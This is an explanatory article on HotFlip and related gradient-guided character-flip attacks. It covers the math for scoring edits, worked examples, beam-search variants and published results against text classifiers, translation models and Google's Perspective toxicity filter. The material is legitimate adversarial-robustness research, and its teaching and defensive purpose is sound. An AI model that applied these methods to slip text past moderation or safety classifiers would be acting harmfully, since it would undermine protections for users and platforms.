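# Gradient-guided character flip attacks on text classifiers and translation models

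## Character-level models and the difficulty of attacking text with gradients

A gradient-guided character flip attack misspells a text so that a neural network gets it wrong while a person can still read it. The attacker uses the network's gradient, computed with the same calculus that trains such networks, to estimate which change of letter will most increase the network's error. The best-known method of this kind is HotFlip (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labelled a news item about the 100th birthday of Soweto, the South African township, as "World" with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier label it "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

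The first version of the paper, from December 2017, covered machine translation as well as news classification. The translation work then became a separate paper, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* by Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018).

### From letters to gradients

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first become numbers. With an alphabet of |V| characters, each character in the text becomes a one-hot vector, a list of |V| numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. If the alphabet were a, b, c and d, the letter c would be (0, 0, 1, 0). The text is then a sequence of these vectors, with blank padding to bring short words up to a common length. The network first multiplies each vector by a learned matrix. Since all entries but one are zero, the multiplication selects one column of the matrix. That column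 is the character's embedding, a short list of real numbers adjusted to suit the task.

A forward pass runs the network from input to output. For a news classifier, the output is a probability for each label. The loss, J(x, y), measures how far this output for text x is from the correct answer y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to y, so a probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. For a translation model, the loss is the sum of this quantity over the words of the correct translation.

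A backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through every layer to compute the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would change if each number in the network changed a little. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and looks for input changes that make the loss rise. This gradient has an entry for every place in every one-hot vector, including the places that hold a zero. HotFlip relies on this because it means one backward pass gives a number for every character that could have stood at each position.

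### The CharCNN-LSTM

Most of the HotFlip experiments attack one design, usually called CharCNN-LSTM after its two main parts, a convolutional network over characters and a recurrent network over words. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* for language modelling, the task of predicting the next word of a text.

The convolutional part handles one word at a time. It lines up the embeddings of the word's characters, with extra symbols for the start and end of the word, and slides a set of filters along them. A filter is a small matrix of learned weights that spans a fixed number of characters, say three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the embeddings underneath, sums the products, adds a constant, and squashes the result to a value between −1 and 1. It keeps only each filter's highest value in the word, so each filter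 roughly detects one short character sequence. The larger of the two models that Kim and colleagues built has 1,100 filters with widths from one to seven characters, so every word, however long, becomes a list of 1,100 numbers. They had expected the filters to detect morphemes, which are meaningful units such as stems and endings, but the sequences were generally not valid morphemes.

This list, call it y, next goes through one or two highway layers. A highway layer computes

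z = t ⊙ g(Wy + b) + (1 − t) ⊙ y

where W and b are learned, g is a simple nonlinear function, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and t is a list of gate values between 0 and 1 that the layer itself computes from y. Where the gate is near 0, the number passes through untouched. Where it is near 1, a mixture of all the filter outputs takes its place. The effect shows in which words end up close together. Before the highway layers, the nearest neighbours of "you" were "your", "young", "four" and "youth", which merely look similar. After them, the nearest was "we".

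Highway layers also improve accuracy, which language modellers measure by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word (lower is better). On a standard English test, the small character model scored 100.3 without highway layers and 92.3 with one. A word-based model of similar size scored 97.6, so the character model's lead depends on highway layers, as *Character-Word LSTM Language Models* (2017) points out.

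The last component is the recurrent network, an LSTM (long short-term memory). It processes the word vectors in order and passes a running state from each word to the next, with gates that control how much of the old state is kept. For news classification, Ebrahimi and colleagues compute the label probabilities from the state after the last word. For translation, the whole stack serves as the encoder, and a second network, the decoder, generates the output word by word.

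The design is attractive because it can compute a vector for any string, including words it never saw in training. A word-based model stores one embedding for each word in its vocabulary and maps all other words to a single "unknown" entry. In Kim and colleagues' character-based model, the vector for "loooook" was close to that for "look", and "misinformed" was close to "informed". The gain in perplexity was largest in languages where words take many endings. With about a million words of training text, the large character model reached a perplexity of 371 in Czech against 493 for its word-based counterpart, and 261 against 357 in Russian. In English it roughly matched the best existing model (78.9 against 78.4) with 19 million parameters instead of 52 million. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) gives much the same reasons for using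 characters in translation, namely the long tail of rare words and the burden of huge embedding tables.

The same property also helps an attacker. In a word-based model, a misspelling can only turn a word into another known word or into "unknown", whereas a character-based model gives each misspelling its own vector, and the attacker has a great many misspellings to choose from. A filter that spans w characters covers any given letter in up to w of its positions, so one wrong letter can change many of the 1,100 numbers. In the network that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked, changing the c in "local" to r produced a vector nearest to that of "moral", and inserting an exclamation mark before the t in "past" produced one nearest to that of "pasturing". Whether character-based networks are more fragile overall than word-based ones is a separate empirical question.

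### Why a letter is not a pixel

Attacks with gradients began with images. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, computes

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J)

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, and ε is a small number. Every pixel gets slightly brighter or darker, in whichever direction raises the loss. Thousands of tiny changes add up to a wrong label, and the picture looks the same as before.

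None of this works for a one-hot vector. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) notes that the set of one-hot vectors does not admit infinitesimal changes. Adding 0.01 to an entry produces a vector that doesn't represent any character. The smallest valid change moves the 1 from one position to another, which is a distance of √2 in the input space whichever two characters are involved. A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the starting point, and that slope is not guaranteed to hold at the end of such a jump.

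Changes to text are also easy for a reader to notice. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, applied the image method directly to a character-based classifier, using a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle. The label changed from means of transportation to company, but the text now began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposec". Changing only the few characters with the largest gradients produced fewer errors, but they were still conspicuous, such as "purboce" for "purpose" and "matorcycle" for "motorcycle".

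An attacker without gradients could try every change. A text of 44 characters over an alphabet of 80 symbols, about the size of the texts in one of HotFlip's timing tests, allows 3,476 different single flips (replacements of one character by another). Testing each one requires a forward pass. There are about 5.9 million possible pairs of flips. A gradient method can replace most of this search only if the gradient, which is strictly valid only for tiny changes, still ranks large changes well enough.

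In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or has no access to it at all. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue for studying white-box attacks because they find or approximate the worst case for a particular model on a particular text, whereas a model that withstands one black-box heuristic may well fail against another.

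An edit is a flip, insertion or deletion of one character, or a swap of two adjacent characters. The budget is the largest number of edits the attacker may make, often set as a share of the text's length. A related measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. It can differ from the number of edits. For example, changing "film" to "flim" takes one swap, but the Levenshtein distance is 2.

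The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked examples, usually mixed with clean ones. For translation, researchers measure damage with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much the word sequences in a translation overlap with those in a human reference, and penalises output that is too short. BLEU doesn't measure meaning, so a good translation that uses different words from the reference can score badly.

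### Attacks before HotFlip

Spammers were altering their emails to get past filters by the late 1990s. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou trace their own line of research to 2004 and 2005, when Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, studied attacks on linear spam classifiers. A linear classifier adds up a fixed weight for each feature of the message. A change therefore has the same effect on the score whatever the rest of the message contains, and the gradient gives that effect exactly, whereas in a deep network the effect depends on the rest of the input and the gradient only approximates it.

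Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, ran a black-box attack on Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. They typed altered insults into its public demonstration. Doubling one letter, to make "idiiot", lowered one sentence's score from 84% to 20%, and putting a dot inside "stupid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%. All nine sample phrases that they report fell from about 80 or 90% to 20% or less. Because the phrases were hand-picked, these results show that the attack can work but not how often it does. They also found that the system was somewhat robust to random misspellings of toxic words, which suggests that the choice of misspelling matters. Jigsaw has since updated the model, but Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still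 found what they call troubling shortcomings on a new set of test phrases.

Belinkov and Bisk tested translation models on unoptimised noise. Their CharCNN-based German-to-English model scored 34.79 BLEU on clean text and 14.02 on text with real human misspellings, collected from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. Swapping two adjacent letters in each word of four or more letters lowered the score to 9.25, and fully scrambling every word lowered it to 1.02. These texts were very noisy, though. The human errors replaced about 40% of the words in the German test set, so we can learn little from these results about what one or two well-chosen edits could do.

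Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) did use gradients, but on words. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* describes their attack on an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The algorithm picks a word, computes the gradient at its embedding, and replaces the word with the dictionary word whose embedding lies closest to the direction the gradient indicates. Changing about 9 words in a review of 71 was enough to make the classifier wrong on all 2,000 training reviews. But the replacements can make the text ungrammatical. Ebrahimi and colleagues quote a case in which "I wouldn't rent this" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this".

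Miyato and colleagues moved the word embeddings a short distance along the gradient, as one would with pixels, and trained the classifier to give the right answer anyway. The shifted embedding matches no word, so an attacker could not produce it with text, and they present the method as a way to make a classifier generalise better, not as a defence. One variant cut the error on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. They also explain that random noise is a poor substitute for the gradient because, in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a step along it hardly changes the loss.

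The closest forerunner is the work of Liang and colleagues, first posted in April 2017, which computed gradients for individual characters. For each text, they marked the 50 characters with the largest gradients as "hot". A word with three or more hot characters counted as a hot word, and adjacent hot words formed a hot phrase. They inserted the most frequent hot phrases of one class into texts of other classes, and used the hot phrases of the text under attack to decide where to make changes. They took misspellings from a list of common typos or swapped characters that look alike, such as the letter l and the digit 1, rather than using gradients to choose the new characters. One such typo, "flim" for "film", changed the classifier's prediction from "Film" with 99.6% confidence to "Company" with 99.0% confidence.

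They checked the gradient entries for the letters i and l in this example and confirmed that the swap pushed the loss in the right direction, but they already had the typo by then. They used the gradient to find where to make the change, and a person chose the letters using a list of typos. Each finished example took about 15 minutes. Misspelling was also a minor part of the attack. Over the 26 examples in their main test, they inserted 2.5 phrases on average and modified only one. HotFlip uses the gradient to choose the replacement letter as well as the position, so no person has to pick the typo.

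## Estimating the effect of a character edit from one gradient

Since a small step along the gradient doesn't produce valid text, HotFlip starts from the possible edits, represents each as a vector, and uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change along it. Ebrahimi's (2018) doctoral dissertation, which extends the HotFlip work, gives the formulas for all four kinds of edit.

### Scoring a flip

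In the four-letter alphabet used earlier, adding (1, 0, −1, 0) to the vector for c gives the vector for a. The added vector has −1 in the old character's entry and +1 in the new one's. For a whole text, the vector v has these two entries at the position of the flip and zeros everywhere else, so x + v is exactly the edited text.

The directional derivative of the loss along v is the dot product of the gradient with v, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries. All but two of these products are zero. If gⱼ(b) stands for the gradient's entry for character b at position j of a word, then a flip from a to b at that position scores

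gⱼ(b) − gⱼ(a)

A first-order estimate uses the gradient to approximate how much a character flip would change the loss, without running the model on the edited text. The attacker picks the flip with the highest estimate.

On its own, the entry gⱼ(b) gives the effect of mixing in a little of b while a stays fully in place, which is impossible in actual text. The attacker therefore needs both terms to compare flips at different positions. When all the candidates are for the same position, the second term is the same for each and can be dropped. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack on language models that look up documents before they answer, uses this shortcut to choose a replacement at a given position.

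The chain rule shows where the entries come from, because a one-hot vector affects the loss only through its embedding. Let e(b) be the embedding of character b, and let hⱼ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position j. Then gⱼ(b) is the dot product e(b) · hⱼ, and the flip score becomes

(e(b) − e(a)) · hⱼ

Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, with e(a) = (0.1, 0.3), e(b) = (0.4, 0.1) and hⱼ = (2, −1). Changing a to b moves the embedding by (0.3, −0.2), so the score is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The one-hot gradient entries are −0.1 for a and 0.7 for b, and their difference is also 0.8.

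One backward pass produces hⱼ for every position, and multiplying these vectors by the embedding matrix gives every gⱼ(b). HotFlip can therefore score all 3,476 flips of the 44-character text mentioned earlier with one forward pass, one backward pass and some subtraction. If the attacker has a different aim, such as removing one word from a translation, only the loss J changes.

This saving limits how the estimates can vary between characters. In the news classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked, each embedding has 25 numbers, so all the estimates at one position depend on the same 25 slopes. Two characters with nearly equal embeddings therefore always get nearly equal scores.

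### Insertions, deletions and swaps

The other edits are sets of flips. In the CharCNN-LSTM, every word has its own block of n positions, with padding after the last letter. When the attacker inserts a letter, it replaces the letter at that position, and each letter from there on moves one place to the right, with the last moving into the padding. The next word is unaffected because it has its own block. An insertion therefore needs at least one padding position at the end of the word.

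Let sₖ be the character that originally stands at position k. Inserting b at position j scores

[gⱼ(b) − gⱼ(sⱼ)] + Σ [gₖ(sₖ₋₁) − gₖ(sₖ)], for k from j + 1 to n

The attacker chooses only the first of these flips, and the spelling of the word determines the rest. A deletion moves the later letters to the left instead, and scores

Σ [gₖ(sₖ₊₁) − gₖ(sₖ)], for k from j to n − 1

A swap of adjacent characters, which Ebrahimi and colleagues added in the translation paper, takes two flips:

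[gⱼ(sⱼ₊₁) − gⱼ(sⱼ)] + [gⱼ₊₁(sⱼ) − gⱼ₊₁(sⱼ₊₁)]

All of these formulas add up the gradient entries for the new word's characters and subtract the sum for the old word's characters.

Insertions and deletions use the same table as flips, but each score is a sum over up to n positions. Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate that generating insertions and deletions takes n times as long as generating flips.

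### A worked example

Take an alphabet of a, b, c and the padding symbol `_`, and the word `ab_`. Suppose that the backward pass gives these entries:

| Position | Current character | a | b | c | `_` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | b | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | `_` | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Flipping the first letter from a to c scores 0.7 − (−0.4) = 1.1. The old character's entry can change which flip scores higher. In the table, c at position 2 has a higher entry (0.5) than b at position 1 (0.3), but the flip to c at position 2 scores 0.5 − (−0.1) = 0.6, while the flip to b at position 1 scores 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7.

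Inserting c at the front gives `cab`. Position 1 changes from a to c (1.1), position 2 from b to a (0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3), and position 3 from padding to b (0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5), for a total of 1.9. Deleting the a gives `b__`. Position 1 changes from a to b (0.7), position 2 changes from b to padding (0.5), and position 3 is unchanged, for a total of 1.2. Swapping the two letters gives `ba_`, for a total of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0.

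The insertion's total is much higher than the flip's, but the insertion also changes three positions where the flip changes one. HotFlip corrects for this by dividing each score by the length (L2 norm) of its vector. Each flip contributes one −1 and one +1, so the squared entries add up to 2 per flip, and a vector made of N flips has length √(2N). The L1 norm, which is the sum of the entries' absolute values, would be 2N.

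| Edit | New word | Score | N | Score ÷ √(2N) | Score ÷ 2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a to c | `cb_` | 1.1 | 1 | 0.778 | 0.550 |
| Insert c in front | `cab` | 1.9 | 3 | 0.776 | 0.317 |
| Delete a | `b__` | 1.2 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Swap a and b | `ba_` | 1.0 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Dividing by √(2N) gives the flip a slightly higher score than the insertion, and dividing by 2N gives it a much higher one. The deletion has N = 2, although the word has three positions, because only positions where the character changes add to the vector's length.

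It isn't obvious that an attacker should normalise the score at all. The normalised score measures how steeply the loss rises per unit of distance, whereas the attacker wants the largest total rise, and an insertion counts as one edit however many letters it moves. But a score that sums many terms also sums their errors. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried both norms on the translation models and found that they "had little impact", and Ebrahimi reports the same for the classifier. Neither work includes figures for the comparison.

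### Why the estimate errs

A character flip can be treated as a gradual path from the original text to the edited one. A quarter of the way along, the input at the flipped position is 75% a and 25% b, a blend that never occurs in training or use. The true change in loss is the average slope over the whole path, while the estimate uses the slope at the start. The two are equal if the loss changes linearly along the path, as a linear spam filter's score does.

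For a smooth loss, most of the error usually comes from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In an image attack this term is close to zero because the entries of v are tiny, but in a flip the nonzero entries are −1 and +1. Ebrahimi cites a finding that including this term adds little to an attack's power, but the attacks tested were on continuous inputs, so the finding is weak evidence about flips.

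Two features of the networks described earlier make the loss bend sharply. One is that each filter keeps only its highest value in the word, so the gradient flows back only through the stretch of letters that gives that value. Suppose a filter reaches 0.6 on one stretch and 0.5 on another, and a flip in the second stretch would raise the value there to 0.9. The filter's output would rise by 0.3, but the gradient through this filter is zero at the flipped letter, so the estimate misses the increase.

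This causes particular trouble for insertions. Take a filter that responds to "cal" in "local". If the attacker puts an x in front, to make "xlocal", the filter matches "cal" one place further right and its output doesn't change. But the estimate compares letters position by position. Positions 3 to 5 have changed from c, a, l to o, c, a, so it wrongly predicts a change in the filter's output. The same error can occur for every filter whose pattern lies wholly to the right of the inserted letter. Some of these errors raise the score and others lower it, so an attacker who always picks the highest score will tend to pick edits whose scores are too high.

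In a possibly related observation, Ebrahimi found that the attacker chose insertions more often than any other edit in German-to-English translation, but mostly chose flips in news classification. Ebrahimi also saw much larger one-hot gradients in the translation experiments, and suggests that the shifted letters contribute a large share of an insertion's estimated loss. It is unclear how much of that estimated loss was real.

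The loss function is also curved. Consider a classifier with two labels that gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The loss depends on the margin, the gap between the network's raw scores for the two labels, and at this point it rises by only about 0.01 for each unit that the margin falls. If an edit cuts the margin by 6, the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.06, but it actually rises by about 1.6 and the classifier now favours the wrong label. This error shrinks the estimates for every edit of the same text by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their order, but it makes estimates from different texts hard to compare.

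### How well the estimate ranks edits

An attacker can use estimates that are too small as long as the best edits rank near the top. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared estimated and true changes in loss on the German test set of their translation paper, about 1,100 sentences from TED talks. For each sentence, they flipped one character in every word at once, choosing the flip with the highest estimate for each word. They then compared the sum of these estimates with the actual rise in the sentence's loss, summed over the words of the translation.

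The two sums had a Spearman correlation of 0.61, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The estimates were less spread out than the true changes, which the researchers attribute to the linear approximation. They call the correlation moderately positive and conclude that the estimate is good enough to rank edits.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because each data point is a whole sentence. A long sentence has more words to flip, and its translation has more words over which the loss can add up, so the estimated and true rises in loss both tend to grow with length. Even if the gradient were useless and gave every flip an estimate of 1, the estimates for a sentence would sum to its number of words, which would probably still correlate with the true rise in loss. The attacker has to choose between edits to the same sentence, and the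 test never compares these. It also includes only the flip with the best estimate in each word, so it can't show whether any of the excluded flips were better.

The test also puts the estimate at a disadvantage, because each score assumes that the rest of the sentence stays the same, but here every other word changed too. The estimate might be more accurate for a single flip, so 0.61 could be too high or too low as a measure of what the attacker needs.

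The timing test in Ebrahimi's dissertation, mentioned earlier, provides more relevant evidence. It compared gradient-based search with exact search on short texts, using the news classifier. Exact search ran the model on every possible flip and found that a single flip was enough to cause an error in 59% of the texts. With gradient-based search, one flip was enough in 34%. Exact search could also find any flip that worked for gradient-based search, so the 34% should lie almost entirely within the 59%. If so, gradient-based search failed to find a successful flip in about four of every ten texts where one existed. It was much faster, though, averaging 0.11 seconds per text that needed one flip, against 10.3 seconds for exact search.

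So the ranking within a text is useful but far from exact. On a conference poster about HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the gradients as a good estimate of the worst case and report that the gradient-based attack needs one more flip on average. The extra flip matters little to an attacker who can change many characters. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether any single typo can break the classifier, because the gradient-based attack can fail even when such a typo exists.

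Ebrahimi also found that the chosen flips move a word's internal representation much further than random changes do, both directly after the convolutional filters and after the highway layers. This confirms that the gradient identifies flips the network is sensitive to, but the comparison doesn't measure how well the estimate ranks them.

A more recent test compares different changes to the same text, though it changes tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of characters. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) look for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of the language model Gemma 2 2B. For 50 such features, they drew candidate replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the one-hot estimate ranked highest and measured the actual effect of each. Within this list, a better rank hardly made an improvement more likely, but the largest gains were concentrated near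 the top. When they drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common among the better-ranked ones.

Cardoso and colleagues also found systematic mistakes. They drew some candidates from the language model's own predictions, without using the gradient. Some of these brought real improvements despite ranking very poorly, and they were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. These findings don't carry over directly to misspellings, because an alphabet is far smaller than a token vocabulary and a CharCNN-LSTM is a very different network. They do suggest that the top-ranked candidates can be useful even when the order below them is mostly noise.

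One remedy is to take the gradient somewhere other than at the current text. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, search for prompts that make a language model produce a chosen kind of output. They put several randomly chosen tokens in the position under attack, compute the gradient at each, and rank every candidate by the dot product of its embedding with the average of these gradients. They reason that first-order approximations "degrade with distance", so an average over several starting points should describe the whole range of candidates better than the gradient at one of them. In their experiments, the average outperformed the gradient at the current token. They use the ranking only to draw up a shortlist, then run the model on each shortlisted candidate and keep the one with the best true value. The estimate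 therefore only has to get a good candidate onto the shortlist, though each candidate checked requires one more forward pass.

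## Choosing several edits: one-shot, greedy and beam search

Most attackers can make more than one edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attack on the news classifier change up to 10% of a text's characters, and raised the limit to 20% in the translation paper. The first-order estimate ranks single edits, so the attacker also needs a way to find edits that work well together.

### Why the best pair can leave out the best single edit

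Suppose a filter responds to "mur" and, in the word "murmur", has a value of 0.9 at the first "mur" and 0.8 at the second. Flipping the u in either one lowers the value there to 0.2. The filter's output is its highest value in the word, so flipping the first u lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.8, flipping the second changes nothing, and flipping both lowers it to 0.2. If the loss rises by as much as the output falls, these three options raise the loss by 0.1, 0 and 0.7.

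Now suppose that a flip in another word raises the loss by 0.3, regardless of any other edits. This is the best single edit, but the best pair that includes it raises the loss by only 0.4, while flipping both u's raises it by 0.7. Something similar can happen with flips in different words, when a text contains several clues to its label and any one of them is enough for the classifier to predict it.

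Trying every combination is already slow for pairs and impractical for larger sets. A text of 200 characters over an alphabet of 96 allows about 3.7 × 10²⁹ ways to flip exactly eight characters. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that choosing the best set of at most m replacements is NP-hard, even for some classifiers with a simple convex output. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the text, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

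### One-shot and greedy search

The one-shot strategy takes the least computation. The attacker computes the gradient once, at the original text, and makes all the edits together. In the HotFlip paper, the attacker applies the r flips with the highest estimates anywhere in the text. In the translation paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead apply the best edit in each word, so the number of edits equals the number of words. This avoids sorting the estimates across the whole text. It also spreads the edits out, whereas the HotFlip version can put several flips into one word, where they share filters and are most likely to interfere with each other. The drawback of the per-word version is that it misspells every word.

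One-shot search would be optimal if the first-order estimate were exact. Lei and colleagues show that under a linear approximation, each replacement contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, so the attacker can simply pick the largest contributions. This approximation fails for "murmur". At the original text, the gradient flows only through the first "mur", so the estimates are about 0.7 for the first u, 0 for the second u and 0.3 for the flip in the other word. If these are the only candidates, a one-shot attacker with two flips picks the first u and the other word, and the loss rises by 0.4.

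Greedy search makes the best edit, runs a new forward and backward pass on the edited text, and repeats. In the example, it starts with the first u. The highest value in the word is now at the second "mur", so the new gradient flows through there and gives the second u an estimate of 0.6. Greedy search picks that edit next and reaches the best pair.

Greedy search succeeded here because the estimated rise in loss for the first u was wrong, at 0.7 when the true rise was 0.1. An attacker who measured the true loss of every flip would have started with the other word and ended at 0.4. In other texts, an equally wrong estimate wastes an edit, and greedy search never goes back to undo it.

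Ebrahimi and colleagues use one-shot attacks mainly for adversarial training, which needs new attacked texts throughout. They use greedy search to remove a word from a translation, and beam search for the hardest task, replacing one word in a translation with another.

### Beam search and its two ranking rules

Beam search keeps a set of b partly edited texts, called the beam, at each step, where b is the beam width. The attacker runs a forward and a backward pass on each text in the beam, scores every possible next edit, and keeps the b highest-scoring edited texts across the whole beam. A width of 1 gives greedy search. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a width of 10 for news classification and 5 for translation. On the news classifier, they found greedy search less effective than beam search, especially when the attack had to make the classifier confident in its wrong answer.

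The scores now have to compare edits to different texts, and the two papers do this differently. HotFlip adds up the estimates along the path. If x₀ is the original text, and x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two edits, a sequence of three edits scores

(estimate of edit 1 at x₀) + (estimate of edit 2 at x₁) + (estimate of edit 3 at x₂)

The translation paper uses

(true loss at x₂) + (estimate of edit 3 at x₂)

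Using the true loss requires no extra computation, because the attacker already needs a forward pass on x₂ to compute its gradient. Under the sum rule, an early estimate that is too high inflates the score of every later text on that path. The true-loss rule replaces earlier estimates with the actual loss once it is known, so only the effect of the newest edit is estimated.

This example uses invented numbers for a beam search with a width of 2 and a budget of two edits. The original text has a loss of 0.5. Three first edits, A, B and C, have estimates of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, so the beam keeps A and B under either rule. The attacker then runs the model on both edited texts and finds a loss of only 0.7 after A and 1.2 after B. The table gives the two best next edits for each text.

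| Edits | Estimate of first edit | True loss after first edit | Estimate of second edit | Sum of estimates | True loss + second estimate | True loss after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| A, E | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B, F | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| B, G | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The sum rule keeps the two pairs that begin with A, and the better of them reaches a loss of 1.0. The true-loss rule keeps the two pairs that begin with B and reaches 1.6. The correct label's probability falls from 61% to 37% under the sum rule and to 20% under the true-loss rule. With four labels, the highest probability is at least 25%, so the true-loss rule's edits change the prediction, while the sum rule's may not.

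Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the true-loss rule performed better, though they give no figures. The choice doesn't matter for greedy search, because all the candidates at a given step come from the same text and both rules rank them the same way.

### What the search costs

Each step of the beam search takes b forward and b backward passes, so r steps take on the order of br of each. Without gradients, the attacker would have to run the model on every possible flip of every text in the beam. With L characters in the text and |V| in the alphabet, this takes on the order of brL|V| forward passes.

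| Strategy | Forward passes | Backward passes | With b = 10, r = 8, L = 200, \|V\| = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 1 | 1 of each |
| Greedy | r | r | 8 of each |
| Beam search with gradients | br | br | 80 of each |
| Beam search with exact losses | brL\|V\| | none | 1,536,000 forward |

Even if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, using the gradient reduces the computation for this beam search by a factor of about 6,400. The counts leave out the time spent sorting the estimates and a final forward pass to check whether the attack worked.

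### Checking the estimates: HotFlip+

Between these extremes, an attacker can use the gradient to discard most edits and run the model on the rest. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) does this with HotFlip+, which it uses to attack a character-level classifier for toxic comments, allowing only flips. HotFlip+ keeps a beam of three sentences. For each one, it makes a first-order estimate of the effect of every possible flip and skips those that score no better than the weakest entry in the beam. It runs the classifier on each remaining candidate and adds the candidate to the new beam if its toxicity score is below that of the most toxic sentence there. The search stops when a sentence's toxicity score falls below 0.5.

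Gil and colleagues compared this with ordinary HotFlip at three beam widths. They also give separate figures for the roughly 85% of sentences that aren't mostly repeated profanity. They report running times relative to the 12 milliseconds per flip taken by a faster attacker, a neural network trained to imitate HotFlip. The last column converts these relative times to seconds.

| Search | Mean flips, all sentences | Mean flips, the 85% | Approximate seconds per sentence |
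|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, width 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| HotFlip, width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip+, width 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

Over all sentences, a beam of five cuts the number of flips by two thirds compared with greedy search. Each flip takes longer, but with so many fewer flips the whole attack takes hardly any more time. Widening the beam from five to ten doubles the time with almost no improvement.

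Nearly all of the benefit of a wider beam comes from the sentences full of repeated profanity. Judging by the two columns of averages, these needed about 79 flips each at width 1 and about 18 at width 5. In the other 85% of sentences, widening the beam from 1 to 10 saved less than a tenth of a flip on average. Repeated insults may resemble the two halves of "murmur", since changing one copy leaves others that the classifier can still detect, but Gil and colleagues don't test this explanation.

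HotFlip+ helps in ordinary sentences too, lowering the mean number of flips from 2.16 to 1.66. Its beam is narrower than beams of five or ten, so the gain must come from checking true scores. For most sentences in this test, then, errors in the gradient estimate added more flips than a narrow search did. This fits the earlier result on the news classifier, where gradient-based search missed many of the single flips that exact search found.

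### When greedy search is good enough

Greedy search has a guarantee when edits have diminishing returns, meaning that adding an edit to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. An objective with this property is called submodular. If the objective also never falls as the set grows, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Lei and colleagues define their objective as the best score the attacker can get by changing only the chosen words. It can't fall as more words become available, since the attacker may leave any of them alone. For submodular objectives that can fall, *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) describes a different guarantee for greedy search, which depends on how fast the objective can change.

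Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. The first is a convolutional network over words with no softmax layer, no overlap between the filters' positions and no negative weights in the output layer, attacked only with replacements that don't lower any filter's output. The second is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function with diminishing returns. The CharCNN-LSTM meets neither set of conditions because its filters overlap and its hidden state has hundreds of numbers.

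"Murmur" shows why the restrictions matter. Flipping both u's raises the loss by 0.7, while flipping them separately raises it by 0.1 and 0, so the returns increase. This happens because the attacker is lowering a filter's value, which the restrictions in the theorem for convolutional networks exclude. The guarantee also assumes that greedy search uses the true objective, whereas HotFlip uses only an estimate.

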